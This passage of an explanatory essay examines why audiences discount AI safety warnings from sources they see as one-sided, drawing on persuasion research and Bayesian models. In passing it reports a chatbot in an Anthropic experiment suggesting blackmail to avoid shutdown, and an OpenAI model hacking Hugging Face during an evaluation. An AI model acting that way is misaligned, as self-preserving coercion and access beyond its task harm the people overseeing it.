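# Public trust in AI safety messaging: how audiences discount sources they see as one-sided

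## Who warns the public about AI, and what it means to be one-sided

AI safety messaging consists of public statements meant to inform or warn people about serious harms from advanced AI, whoever makes them. The gravest of these harms is existential risk, the possibility that AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. The Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on September 30, found that 73 percent of Americans are very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, and that 74 percent have little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, who are among the people giving that warning. Nobody can check such a warning by waiting to find out whether it is true, so listeners rely on their opinion of the speaker. Psychologists have studied how people do this since the 1940s, though very few of their experiments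 involve speakers on AI.

### The speakers and what each stands to gain

The companies that build the most capable AI systems also warn about them. In September 2026 the chief executives of several called for a slowdown in development, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #81*, a newsletter of the nonprofit Center for AI Safety. Two of these companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, were then preparing to sell shares to the public. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, put the reported valuations at close to $2 trillion for Anthropic and more than $1 trillion for OpenAI. It is unclear how warnings affect such valuations. Talk of extinction can bring regulation and frighten customers, but it also gives investors reason to think the product is extraordinarily powerful. Warnings also suit Anthropic's image, because the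 company has long pitched itself as the more responsible of the leading developers, as Huamani noted in *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development*. A suspicious listener can therefore find a selfish motive whether the company warns or reassures.

Many employees of AI companies hold shares, so a slower industry would probably cost them money. But more than 1,300 staff of leading AI companies signed a letter in July 2026 asking for tools to slow automated AI development, Nolan reported. Samuel Marks, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are." If Marks is right, the people with the most to lose from a slowdown worry most. Financial interest alone doesn't explain that well, unless fear of AI raises the share price.

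Academic scientists usually have less money tied to share prices, though a striking warning can bring them attention and grants. The best-known academics warning about AI are Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared a Turing Award, computing's highest honor, for their work on neural networks. Their colleagues are divided. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* reports that most AI experts in universities and industry see no scientific support for claims of imminent danger to humanity, but it cites no count of them. In a 2022 survey by the research group AI Impacts, the typical machine learning researcher put the chance of AI causing human extinction or something similarly severe at 5 percent, and at 10 percent when the question named loss of control over advanced systems. The two reports are largely compatible, because a researcher can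 believe a catastrophe has a 5 percent chance of happening someday and still reject claims that it is imminent.

Nonprofits also warn the public about AI. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) spent most of its history on technical research into keeping powerful AI under control. In 2023 it shifted toward policy and public communication, and it now seeks an international agreement to halt progress toward AI smarter than humans. MIRI relies on donors. Its 2025 fundraiser brought in about $3.4 million, 56 percent of the goal, according to MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser*; together with separate large gifts, that roughly tripled its reserves.

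ControlAI, a nonprofit in Britain and the United States, wants an international ban on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. In *Preventing extinction from ASI on a $50M yearly budget*, its leaders, Miotti, Amadori and Alfour, estimated that about $50 million a year would give it a concrete chance of winning the ban within a few years. The Future of Life Institute campaigns for limits on AI and funds others' work on the subject. PauseAI, founded in 2023, organizes volunteers and street protests for a halt. None of these groups sells AI, but an organization that raises money to fight a danger has a reason to emphasize it, whatever its staff believe.

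Financial ties to AI companies may also make warnings about AI milder than the speakers' real opinions. Dustin Moskovitz, a cofounder of Facebook, and Jaan Tallinn, an early Skype employee, are among the most influential donors to AI safety work, and both invested early in Anthropic. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who has criticized that company's safety practices, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that many people in the movement risk being "too cozy with AI companies" and too reluctant to propose measures that would hurt them.

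More recently, paid content creators have also begun warning the public about AI. The Frame Fellowship, an eight-week program that ended with an event in Berkeley, supported experienced creators on condition that 60 percent of their output in that period dealt with AI's effects on society. Content about automation at work counted toward that share, as did content about catastrophe. ControlAI has paid for videos on established channels to reach a larger audience. One paid collaboration drew 1.6 million views, while all the videos on its own YouTube channel in 2025 and 2026 drew just over 8,000 in total. Creators earn fees and, if the subject becomes popular, gain an audience.

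The opposite message also has rich backers. Meta, OpenAI and technology figures allied with President Trump have funded super PACs, American political committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums. These funders stand to gain from lighter regulation. The committees call the AI safety community "doomers," a mostly hostile label for people who think AI catastrophe is likely, and accuse it of holding back American progress. OpenAI has thus both warned about AI and funded groups that attack people who do so. Merve Hickok, who heads a nonprofit for fairness and accountability in AI, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that the money going to the opposing camps has polarized the field.

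### From the 2023 letters to September 2026

- March 2023: The Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking AI developers to pause, for at least six months, the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model.
- May 2023: The Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that placed the risk of extinction from AI beside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it, as did Hinton and Bengio.
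- September 2025: Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book for general readers. MIRI (2025) hoped it would rally "enough key decision-makers and regular people to take AI seriously."
- 2025 and 2026: Safety groups moved into paid social media. ControlAI counted 14 videos made with creators in 2025, and the Future of Life Institute funded 30 media projects.
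- July 21, 2026: OpenAI disclosed that its models had hacked into Hugging Face, an online library of AI models and data, during an evaluation, as Fatimah (2026), in *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*, reported.
- September 2026: Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a public warning about extinction, and serving colleagues backed him. Within about 48 hours politicians in the United States and Britain had responded, by the account of Fortune (2026).

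Over these three and a half years, the warnings moved from letters signed by famous people to a trade book, sponsored videos and employees' personal posts. Audiences now hear the same claim from speakers with very different motives.

### Credibility and discounting

Source credibility is how believable a communicator seems to an audience. Researchers usually divide it into expertise and trustworthiness, following Carl Hovland's group at Yale University, which set much of the agenda for persuasion research after the Second World War. As Crano and Riffat restate the division in *The Demise of Trust*, expertise is the speaker's perceived ability to produce valid information, and trustworthiness is whether the speaker seems to want to inform people or to win them over for personal gain. A speaker can have one without the other. An engineer with a fortune in company stock may know a great deal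 and still inspire little trust, while a sincere volunteer at a protest may be trusted but lack expertise.

Discounting means giving a message less weight because of what one believes about its source. The classic demonstration is *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness* (Hovland and Weiss, 1951). Hovland and Weiss gave Yale history students a booklet of four short articles on current disputes, such as whether anyone could yet build a practicable atomic submarine. All students read the same text for a given article, but the source named at the end varied. Some saw the submarine article attributed to the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, whom 94 percent of the class had rated trustworthy, and others saw it attributed to the Soviet newspaper *Pravda*, which 1 percent had rated trustworthy.

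Immediately after reading, students' opinions moved toward the article's position in a net 23 percent of cases when the source was trusted, and in under 7 percent when it was not. They learned the facts about equally well either way, answering 84 and 82 percent of the quiz questions correctly, so they were less likely to believe the distrusted writer even though they had learned what the article said.

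Four weeks later the gap had closed. Agreement with the trusted sources had fallen and agreement with the distrusted ones had risen, a pattern psychologists call the sleeper effect. Hovland and Weiss proposed that readers gradually stop connecting the content with its source. They did not expect this to happen when the subject itself reminds people of the speaker. For listeners who already know MIRI or Anthropic, extinction from AI may well be such a subject.

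The experiment's main analysis rests on 61 students who had no choice about what they read. The experiment also lacked a neutral source for comparison, so it can't show how much of the difference came from distrust lowering belief and how much from prestige raising it.

One further result bears directly on the word "one-sided." Hovland and Weiss asked whether each author had been fair to the facts on both sides or had written "a one-sided report." These are the shares of judgments that called the author fair:

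| | Reader already agreed | Reader disagreed or had no opinion |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted source | 78% | 58% |
| Distrusted source | 61% | 52% |

Readers' agreement with an author raised their rating of the author's fairness about as much as a trusted name did. The groups were small, with 43 to 79 judgments each, and the figures varied a good deal by topic. But the articles were identical, so when people call a source one-sided, they are partly reporting their own opinion on the question.

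### What listeners may mean by "one-sided"

People may call a speaker one-sided because the speaker has seen evidence pointing both ways and passes on only some of it. Drew Spartz, who makes YouTube videos about AI safety, told an audience in Berkeley about his video on an Anthropic experiment in which a chatbot suggested it could use blackmail to avoid being shut down. The video flopped at first. Spartz then replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder," based on a detail buried in Anthropic's paper, and the video reached 10 million views, The Philadelphia Inquirer reported. The detail came from the research, but a viewer might object that Spartz chose it over everything else in the paper.

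People may also call a source one-sided because the speaker gains if the listener believes the message. People generally find such a source less credible however expert it is, as Crano and Riffat note. But an interest is only a reason to suspect that a speaker is leaving out evidence, since a company with shares to sell may still report its test results in full. Speakers with nothing to gain can also be selective. Coxon, for example, left Anthropic before his shares there vested, though he still holds equity in OpenAI, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Leaving when he did weakens the suspicion that he wanted to raise Anthropic's value, but it doesn't show whether he overlooks reassuring evidence.

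Some speakers hold a strong view and say so. "We are not exaggerating for effect," MIRI wrote of its book's thesis that the default outcome of building superintelligence is lethal. Hovland's group tied trustworthiness to a speaker's intent to state what he or she considers most valid, and a sincere pessimist is trustworthy by that standard. Audiences may still doubt the speaker's judgment. People with a settled view, whether alarmed or unworried, interpret new events to fit it without hiding anything. For example, people described the Hugging Face incident in conflicting ways that could all be sincere. Many headlines called OpenAI's agent "rogue." Alan Woodward, a visiting professor of cybersecurity at the University of Surrey, disagreed: "It was asked to do something, and it did it," he told Stokel-Walker (2026), in *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack*. In his view the agent had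 cheated at its task.

These complaints are often made together, so they are easy to confuse, but one can be true without the other. Hank Green, a popular science presenter, had a financial interest because he made a paid video with ControlAI. Asked for his own opinion, he said he leans toward thinking "it's silly to think AI would kill us." A viewer who discounts his video because of the fee has a reasonable point about money but would be wrong to assume he believes in the cause.

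A speaker may also sound one-sided because the facts mostly point one way. Reporters covering an election give the candidate who is ahead more good news, since being ahead is good news, and supporters of the other candidate may hear bias. Suppose nine out of ten studies on a question find harm. An honest speaker who mentions three of the ten at random has a 70 percent chance of mentioning only harm. If only five of the ten find harm, the chance is about 8 percent. Three pieces of bad news in a row should therefore make a listener suspicious of the speaker only if the listener already believes that the evidence is mixed. With AI, people disagree about whether it is. MIRI calls its forecast "the most direct extrapolation" from what people now know about the technology, while many experts think the forecast goes far beyond the evidence.

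## How much a one-sided source should be discounted

A listener who hears three pieces of bad news in a row, and wonders whether the speaker picked them out, has a problem in probability. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a belief when new evidence arrives, shows how far to discount the speaker. The arithmetic is simplest with odds. A 10 percent chance that an AI system is dangerous is the same as odds of 1 to 9. On hearing a message, the listener multiplies these odds by the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the message is if the claim is true than if it is false:

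posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the listener's odds before the message, and the posterior odds are those after it.

### The same alarm from two sources

Suppose the listener initially thinks there is a 10 percent chance that the system is dangerous, or odds of 1:9. A candid source examines the system and either raises an alarm or gives a reassurance. It raises the alarm 90 percent of the time if the system is dangerous and 10 percent of the time if it is safe, so its alarm has a likelihood ratio of 90/10, or 9. An alarm therefore multiplies the listener's odds by 9, from 1:9 to 9:9, and the listener should now put the chance of danger at 50 percent.

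Suppose the listener hears from a one-sided source, one expected to report only evidence pointing one way. The source raises the alarm 99.9 percent of the time if the system is dangerous and 90 percent of the time if it is safe. The likelihood ratio is 99.9/90, or about 1.11. The odds of danger rise from 1:9 to 1.11:9, so the listener's belief in danger rises from 10 percent to about 11 percent.

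| | Alarm if dangerous | Alarm if safe | Belief after an alarm | Belief after a reassurance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candid source | 90% | 10% | 50% | 1.2% |
| One-sided source | 99.9% | 90% | 11% | 0.1% |

The one-sided source misses only one dangerous system in a thousand, while the candid source misses one in ten, but the one-sided source's alarms are weak evidence of danger because it would probably have raised them even if the system were safe. A source that raised the alarm every time would tell the listener nothing. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, calls such an alarm a neutral signal, meaning that it is equally probable whatever the truth is.

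Reassurance from the one-sided source, unlike its warnings, should count for more than the same words from the candid source. The one-sided source reassures listeners about 10 percent of safe systems and only 0.1 percent of dangerous ones, so its reassurance has a likelihood ratio of 1/100 for danger. A listener who hears it should think the chance of danger is less than a tenth of what it would be if the reassurance had come from the candid source.

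The listener expects the one-sided source to raise the alarm 91 percent of the time, and each alarm raises belief in danger by about one percentage point. In the other 9 percent of cases, belief falls by almost ten points, so the average change is zero, as it has to be for anyone who reasons consistently. The blog post *Calibrate Your Ad Response* applies this test to car advertisements. It says that people who expect an advertisement to make them like the car more are overreacting, and should adjust until they expect no change on average. Someone who comes away from every video about AI catastrophe more frightened, and could have predicted it, is overreacting too.

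Listeners can also discount too much. An alarm from the one-sided source is still slight evidence of danger, so a listener who becomes *less* worried just because a known pessimist has spoken is making a mistake. Becoming less worried can be reasonable when the speaker also presents evidence. If a motivated speaker with plenty of time and money offers a weak argument as the best one available, the listener can reasonably conclude that no strong argument exists.

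### When the listener is unsure about the source

Listeners seldom know whether a source is candid or one-sided. Suppose a skeptic considers both equally likely and puts the chance that a system is dangerous at 10 percent. An alarm from the source is then evidence about both the source and the system.

The skeptic first works out how often each source would raise the alarm:

- Candid: (10% × 90%) + (90% × 10%) = 18%
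- One-sided: (10% × 99.9%) + (90% × 90%) = 91%

The two kinds of source started out equally likely, so one alarm lowers the chance that this one is candid from 50 percent to 18/(18 + 91), or about 17 percent.

A worried listener, who already puts the danger at 90 percent, does the same calculation and gets a different result:

- Candid: (90% × 90%) + (10% × 10%) = 82%
- One-sided: (90% × 99.9%) + (10% × 90%) = 99%

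This listener's confidence that the source is candid falls only to 82/(82 + 99), or about 45 percent, because the listener expected an honest source to sound the alarm. The skeptic expected an honest source to be reassuring, so an alarm gives the skeptic more reason for suspicion.

The two listeners heard the same words, began with the same opinion of the speaker and reasoned correctly, so they now disagree about the speaker's honesty only because they already disagreed about the danger. The gap widens if the speaker raises alarms about two more systems and nobody learns whether any of the three alarms was right. The skeptic's confidence in the speaker's honesty then drops below 1 percent, while the worried listener's is still about 36 percent. The third alarm barely affects the skeptic, whose belief that the third system is dangerous rises from 10 to about 11 percent.

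Sound reasoning may therefore explain at least part of why the Yale students rated identical articles as fairer when they already agreed with them. The calculation can't show how much of the difference was due to favoritism instead.

The same arithmetic applies to a company that nearly always gives reassurances, say about 99.9 percent of safe systems and 90 percent of dangerous ones. After one reassurance, the skeptic's confidence that the company is candid falls only from 50 to 45 percent, while the worried listener's falls to 17 percent. People who think AI is probably safe will find the warning groups suspicious and the company believable, and people who fear AI will find the reverse.

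*Media Bias and Reputation* (Gentzkow and Shapiro, 2005) builds a general theory of the news business on this effect. In the model, consumers are unsure how good a news outlet is at finding the truth, and they rationally think better of it when its reports match what they already believed. Suppose an outlet either always knows whether a system is dangerous or just tosses a coin, and the skeptic thinks the two equally likely. A reassuring report raises the skeptic's confidence that the outlet knows from 50 to 64 percent, while an alarming report lowers it to 17 percent.

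An outlet that wants a reputation for quality has a reason to slant its reports toward its customers' opinions, even if its owners have no politics at all. Gentzkow and Shapiro found that this can leave everyone worse off, including the customers. The incentive weakens when customers get independent evidence of what happened, because a slanted report can then damage the outlet's reputation. Competition between independently owned outlets can also reduce bias. Independent evidence of whether AI will cause human extinction won't arrive in time to discredit anyone, so speakers on either side run little risk of exposure when they tell an audience what it already believes.

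### What listeners should make of silence

A source can be one-sided by making false statements or by leaving out true ones. Charness, Oprea and Yuksel (2018) call these bias by commission and bias by omission. Listeners need to treat the two differently. If a source raises alarms only when it finds something, and otherwise keeps quiet, its alarm deserves as much weight as a candid source's, because it leaves out information only when it says nothing.

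Milgrom analyzed how a listener should interpret silence from an interested party. In his model, a salesman has several pieces of information about a product. He can withhold any of them but can't misreport them, perhaps because the law forbids it or the buyer can test the product. Milgrom proved that if the buyer can tell when the salesman is withholding something, the salesman ends up disclosing everything that matters to the purchase.

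Suppose, for example, that AI companies know how their systems scored on a safety test, from 1 (least safe) to 5 (safest), and that every score is equally common. If customers treated a silent company as average, at 3, any company with a 4 or a 5 would publish its score. The silent companies would then have scores of 1 to 3, and customers who realized this would expect a 2. Companies with a 3 would now publish as well, and then those with a 2. Only companies with the worst score gain nothing by publishing, so customers should treat silence as a 1. Milgrom calls this "extreme skepticism."

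Alarming facts support the case of a group that warns about AI, so if such a group tests a system and then won't discuss the results, listeners should suspect that it found little to worry about.

Milgrom pointed out that this reasoning requires the buyer to be able to check, in effect, the statement "I have reported everything I know." Often nobody can check it, because a silent company may have failed a safety test or never run one. Suppose half of all systems would fail. A customer who is certain that the company ran the test and would have published a pass should take silence as proof of failure. If the customer thinks there is only an even chance that the company ran the test, silence should raise the estimated chance of failure from 50 percent to 67 percent. A company can therefore protect itself by keeping the public unsure about what it has tested.

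Listeners also have limited attention. Milgrom considered a buyer who can take in only a few of a salesman's many facts. The salesman presents the most favorable ones, and the buyer assumes that everything left out is no better than the weakest fact shown. A short video or newspaper interview about AI is much the same, since even a scrupulous speaker has to leave out most of the evidence.

The effect of this selection depends on how much material the speaker had to choose from. Suppose a group runs several tests on one system, each as reliable as the candid source above, and the tests err independently. If at least one test raises the alarm, the group announces that a test has done so and leaves out the other results. The listener again starts at 10 percent.

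| Tests run | Chance of at least one alarm if the system is safe | Belief in danger after the announcement |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 50% |
| 3 | 27% | 29% |
| 10 | 65% | 15% |
| 22 | 90% | 11% |

With 22 tests, the group is almost exactly as uninformative as the one-sided source, even though it has misreported nothing. If listeners also learned that the other 21 tests had found nothing, they should conclude that the system is almost certainly safe. In practice, tests of the same system tend to share flaws, so their errors are not independent and a frightening result would lose its value more slowly as tests are added. But a listener who hears one such result and doesn't know how many tests were run can't tell whether to put the chance of danger at 50 percent or 11 percent.

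### Why an honest adviser may shade a report

Speakers who expect to be heard again also have to think about their reputations. Sobel (1985), in *A Theory of Credibility*, studied an adviser whose motives the listener doesn't know. The adviser becomes credible by consistently providing accurate and valuable information. In Sobel's model, an honest adviser always tells the truth, but one who is secretly an opponent can tell the truth for a while to gain trust and then lie when the stakes are high.

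Morris's *Political Correctness* (2001) shows that even honest advisers may have a reason to lie. His example is a social scientist who is not racist but has concluded that affirmative action is a poor remedy for racism. If she tells a policy maker this, he will think she is more likely to be racist and will discount her advice on other subjects. She may therefore recommend affirmative action against her own judgment. In the model, she cares only about good policy and does this so that people will listen to her next time.

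In Morris's model, an adviser receives a private, imperfect hint about which of two equally likely situations is real. An honest adviser wants the listener to make the right decision. A biased adviser always pushes in one direction, and the listener knows which direction that is. When the advice is about danger, a biased adviser always wants the listener to be more alarmed.

Suppose the hint is right three times out of four, and the listener thinks it equally likely that the adviser is honest or biased. If an honest adviser reports truthfully and a biased one always raises the alarm, the listener's confidence in the adviser's honesty changes as follows:

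| What the adviser reports | What turns out to be true | Confidence that the adviser is honest |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm | Danger | 43% |
| Alarm | No danger | 20% |
| Reassurance | Either | 100% |

An adviser who raises the alarm loses some trust even when the alarm proves correct. When the danger is real, a biased adviser always raises the alarm, while an honest one does so 75 percent of the time because the hint is sometimes wrong. A correct alarm is therefore slightly more typical of the biased adviser. In the earlier example, too, a correct alarm lowers confidence in the source's candor from 50 to 47 percent.

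Honest advisers who see signs of danger therefore have to choose between helping the listener now and keeping their influence for later. Some will give false reassurances to avoid looking biased, and listeners who understand this will learn less from reassurances as well as from warnings. Morris proved that if later decisions matter enough compared with the present one, the adviser's messages convey nothing. *Biased recommendations from biased and unbiased experts* reports a similar result from a laboratory experiment, in which unbiased experts tried to look unbiased by recommending the opposite of what a biased expert would favor.

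A researcher may hold back information that her audience would want because she fears how they will see her. She may play down a real worry if she expects to be taken for a "doomer", or hesitate to report that a system looks safe when her colleagues are suspicious of industry money.

But listeners' suspicion also gives biased advisers a reason to hold back and helps listeners learn whom to trust. Morris found that the overall effect could be good or bad. The problem is less severe if honest advisers value telling the truth for its own sake, and it can disappear if they can later prove what they knew. Morris therefore limited his conclusions to "soft" information, such as an expert's overall judgment. This includes a researcher's estimate of the chance of extinction but not the recorded output of a test.

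### Why a biased adviser can still be worth hearing

A strong bias can also make an adviser worth consulting, because an unexpected message from a biased source carries great weight, as the table of the two sources shows. The political scientist Randall Calvert showed in 1985 that rational decision makers should sometimes seek out advisers who share their leanings. His argument doesn't assume that biased advice is easier to get or that people enjoy agreement.

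A regulator might think there is a 10 percent chance that a system is dangerous and be willing to block it only if that chance passes 60 percent. An alarm from the candid source would raise the estimate only to 50 percent, so that source is useless for this decision because the regulator would allow the system whatever it reported.

Suppose the regulator now consults the company that almost always gives reassurances. The company raises an alarm about 10 percent of dangerous systems and 0.1 percent of safe ones, a likelihood ratio of 100. Its alarm raises the regulator's estimated probability that the system is dangerous from 10 percent to 92 percent, so the regulator blocks the system. A biased adviser who shares the regulator's inclination to approve can change a decision that an unbiased adviser can't.

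Myers (1998) applied Calvert's argument to foreign policy in *When biased advice is a good thing*. When an adviser who usually favors a course of action recommends against it, a leader gets a warning that a neutral adviser could not have given. A newspaper's endorsement of a candidate from the party it usually opposes is useful to voters for the same reason.

The benefit is small in this example. The company would raise an alarm about roughly one system in 92 and stay quiet about nine out of ten dangerous systems. The regulator would do much better with two candid advisers whose errors were independent. An alarm from both would raise the probability of danger to 90 percent, and both would sound the alarm about 81 percent of dangerous systems. Calvert's argument matters most when advice is hard to get and absorb, so that the decision maker can't just ask more people.

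How much to discount a one-sided source also depends on how surprising its message is. If MIRI announced that a powerful new system was safe, that would be strong evidence. A warning from an AI company would once have been comparably strong, but the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic have warned about AI for years, so another warning from either would surprise few listeners.

### A biased source or a one-sided reality

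All these calculations assume that the listener knows how often each kind of source raises false alarms, which can't be worked out from the messages alone. The candid source will raise the alarm for 90 percent of systems if all of them are dangerous, and the one-sided source will do the same if all of them are safe. A listener who collected a thousand messages from each source in these situations would find about 900 alarms both times and couldn't tell from them which source was candid.

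The skeptic and the worried listener reached conclusions about their source only by relying on what they already believed about the danger. More messages of the same kind won't settle the matter, so outside information is needed.

Listeners can get some evidence of candor from claims they can check, such as a warning that a particular system will do a particular thing by a particular date. In the worked example, one false alarm lowers confidence in the source's candor from 50 to 10 percent, and a second lowers it to about 1 percent. One true alarm lowers it only from 50 to 47 percent, because candid and one-sided sources both nearly always warn about real dangers. A list of past warnings that came true is therefore weak evidence of candor, although it may show expertise. Listeners learn much more from what the source said about things that turned out to be harmless, because a candid source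 will have given reassurances about most of them.

A long record of accuracy helps show that a source can be trusted, but only to a degree. Sobel's hidden opponent also builds an excellent record, then deceives once the stakes are high enough. Benabou and Laroque, in *Using Privileged Information To Manipulate Markets*, added that even honest insiders are sometimes wrong. An investor who loses money on a tip can't be sure whether the tipster lied or made a mistake, so a dishonest tipster can mislead the market repeatedly without ever being fully found out. A good record on small matters also may not carry over to large ones, since a group could be right about chatbots misbehaving in tests but wrong about extinction.

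Listeners can also consider what a speaker gave up to send a message. A costly signal is a statement or act that people believe because an insincere speaker would lose a lot by making it. Suppose one sincere researcher in four would give up a fortune in shares to warn the public, but only one insincere researcher in a hundred would. A listener who began with even odds that a researcher was sincere should be 96 percent confident after seeing the researcher do so. But a sincere researcher can still be unreliable, and might have raised the alarm about nine out of ten safe systems.

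## How people judge a biased source in experiments

Listeners rarely know how often a source raises false alarms, so they make a rougher judgment about why the speaker gave the message. In the 1970s the psychologists Alice Eagly, Wendy Wood and Shelly Chaiken based an account of persuasion on this judgment. Listeners have less reason to think that the facts explain a message if the speaker's background or audience already explains it. But if the message contradicts what they would expect from the speaker's background and audience, the facts are the most likely explanation left, and listeners should find the speaker more convincing.

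Psychologists call such explanations attributions. Researchers have used disputes over pollution, foreign aid and lawsuits to test how people make them, but have hardly ever tested this with speakers on AI.

### Why did the speaker say that?

*Generality of the causal inference mediation of opinion change* (Wood, 1978) describes the main test by Eagly, Wood and Chaiken, published in 1978. Participants learned about a small town in the American West whose largest company was polluting a river. The company could overhaul its waste disposal at once and risk financial trouble, or change gradually and risk ruining the river for good. The researchers described the dispute so that participants started out neutral. Participants then received a campaign speech by a lawyer running for mayor, who always took the environmental side.

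Some participants also learned whether the lawyer had previously sided with environmental or industrial interests. An environmental background gave them reason to suspect a knowledge bias, a skewed view of the facts. Participants could also learn whether he was addressing company workers or a friendly crowd of environmentalists and business owners who depended on tourism. The friendly crowd gave them reason to suspect a reporting bias, where a speaker knows the facts but won't state them all.

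A lawyer's speech for the environmental side was less persuasive when he had an environmental past or seemed to be telling his audience what it wanted to hear. Participants thought the lawyer with the environmental past was sincere but doubted his grasp of the facts, while they thought the one who seemed to be pleasing his audience was insincere. The speech was more persuasive when the lawyer had an industrial past or was speaking to company workers.

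Wood listed nine earlier studies, the oldest from 1942, in which speakers who took unexpected positions generally seemed more honest and expert, and changed more minds. In one of the best known, from 1966, Elaine Walster, Elliot Aronson and Darcy Abrahams found that a criminal was more persuasive when he argued for tougher law enforcement, against his own interest, than when he argued for leniency.

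These comparisons can exaggerate how much being predictable hurts a speaker. In 1968 Koeske and Crano added a speaker about whom listeners had no expectations. Compared with that speaker, the predictable one seemed slightly less credible but was just as persuasive. So at least some of the gap between surprising and predictable speakers in the other studies may be a bonus for being surprising. Wood also noted that the expected effects didn't always appear, and that few researchers had checked what their participants expected the speaker to say.

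Wood suspected that surprise can also fail to make a speaker more believable. Social judgment theory, which Muzafer Sherif and Carl Hovland published in 1961, holds that people compare a message with their own opinion and reject it if the two are too far apart. Wood reasoned that listeners who find a position unacceptable won't believe that the facts led anyone to it, and will look for a bias even in a speaker they had no reason to suspect. If so, an unexpected speaker could make a moderate warning about AI more believable but would do little to make people believe that AI will kill everyone, at least among those who find the claim absurd.

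### Honest but biased

Participants didn't think the lawyer with the environmental past was lying, yet they gave his speech less weight. Credibility is usually divided into expertise and trustworthiness, and this result doesn't fit that division easily. Wallace, Wegener and Petty (2020), in *When Sources Honestly Provide Their Biased Opinion*, argued that some earlier researchers had confused bias with untrustworthiness, and set out to show that each affects credibility separately.

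In one experiment, 169 undergraduates read an invented story about aid workers, Courthouse News reported. One of the workers, Roger, recommended sending aid to a place called Rutu. Participants who learned that Roger had worked in Rutu thought he was biased, according to Science 2.0. They still considered him trustworthy, expert and likable, but they found his recommendation less credible. Laura Wallace, the lead researcher, compared such sources to a grandmother who says that her grandson is the best soccer player around. People think she is sincere but don't rely on her opinion.

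Roger's old job could have counted in his favor, since someone who has worked in Rutu presumably knows what people there need. Similarly, AI safety researchers have gained expertise from years of studying how AI could go wrong, but those years also give listeners a reason to think the researchers see danger everywhere.

Mimikama's *Almost as unbelievable as fake news* describes a further study, unpublished at the time, in which Wallace's group found that a change of position made a biased source more credible but not a dishonest one. Wallace's explanation was that an honest person with a bias must have had a strong reason to abandon the old view, while a liar may have found a new reason to lie. A campaigner who publicly withdrew a warning about AI would therefore gain credibility mainly with people who already thought the campaigner was honest.

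The distinction between knowledge bias and reporting bias describes sincere campaigners better than an accusation of lying does. A listener who suspects MIRI of knowledge bias already believes the group means what it says, so more proof of sincerity won't help. Giving up valuable shares to speak out, for example, mainly weakens the suspicion of reporting bias.

How much of a message people should disregard also depends on whether its source is biased or dishonest. Wallace pointed out that an honest but biased source is at least useful for understanding one side of an issue, while a dishonest one may not even be useful for that. Critics who treat sincere campaigners as liars lose a good way to learn the strongest case for worrying about AI.

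### People who know they have heard only one side

These experiments show that people discount sources they think are biased, but not whether they discount them by the right amount, because nobody can say exactly how much weight the mayoral candidate's speech deserved. Other researchers have used tasks with answers they could check, and participants usually corrected too little for bias.

Brenner, Koehler and Tversky (1996), in *On the Evaluation of One-sided Evidence*, gave 137 students short descriptions of six legal disputes based on real cases. In one, a union representative sued a drugstore chain for false arrest after a manager had him handcuffed for trespassing. Some students read the arguments for both sides of every case. The rest read only the plaintiff's arguments in two cases, only the defendant's in two others, and no arguments in the remaining two. All the students estimated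 how many of 20 people who had read both sides had voted for the plaintiff, and gave a range they were 90 percent sure contained the right number.

The researchers made it as easy as they could to correct for the missing side. They repeatedly told students with one-sided information that the 20 voters had seen both sides. The arguments contained no facts beyond those in the background description, so students could have guessed most of what the other side would say. These were the average results:

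| Arguments read | Estimated votes for plaintiff (of 20) | Width of the 90% range | Average error, in percentage points of the vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither side | 10.3 | 10.8 | 21 |
| Plaintiff only | 12.3 | 10.5 | 22 |
| Defendant only | 9.5 | 10.3 | 18 |
| Both sides | 11.3 | 11.1 | 18 |

Students leaned toward whichever side they had read. They also gave slightly narrower ranges than students who had read both sides, although they knew less and should have been less sure. Brenner and colleagues attributed this to coherence, meaning that people feel confident when everything they have heard points the same way. Students who had read only the defendant's side were as accurate as those who had read both, but students who had read only the plaintiff's side were less accurate.

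One-sided arguments had a larger effect on 203 other students, who watched actors playing lawyers argue for almost four minutes each. Students who saw only the plaintiff's lawyer expected 12.6 votes for the plaintiff, compared with 7.7 among those who saw only the defendant's lawyer. In the written version, one-sided arguments had the most influence when the voters were evenly split and both sides had strong arguments. Disputes among experts about AI are probably closer to those cases than to clear-cut ones.

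In a final experiment, the researchers asked half the students, before they made their estimates, to rate whether the missing side's arguments would be weaker or stronger than the ones they had read. Asking this question cut the gap between plaintiff-only and defendant-only estimates from 7.1 votes to 2.7. The students rated the missing arguments as only slightly weaker, so contempt for the other side can't explain the original bias. Apparently, most of them hadn't considered how strong the missing arguments might be until they were asked.

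### Evidence that never comes to mind

Treating the evidence one is shown as if it were all the evidence is called selection neglect. Enke (2020), in *What You See Is All There Is*, measured it with a number game in which participants knew exactly how the source chose what to show them. Each round worked as follows:

1. A computer drew six numbers at random from 50, 70, 90, 110, 130 and 150. The participant's task was to estimate their average.
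2. The participant saw one of the six and guessed whether the average was above or below 100.
3. A computerized source then showed the participant more of the numbers. After a guess of "above," it showed every remaining number above 100. It added numbers below 100 only if it needed them to bring the total shown to three. After a guess of "below," it did the reverse.
4. The participant estimated the average and could earn more money by being closer.

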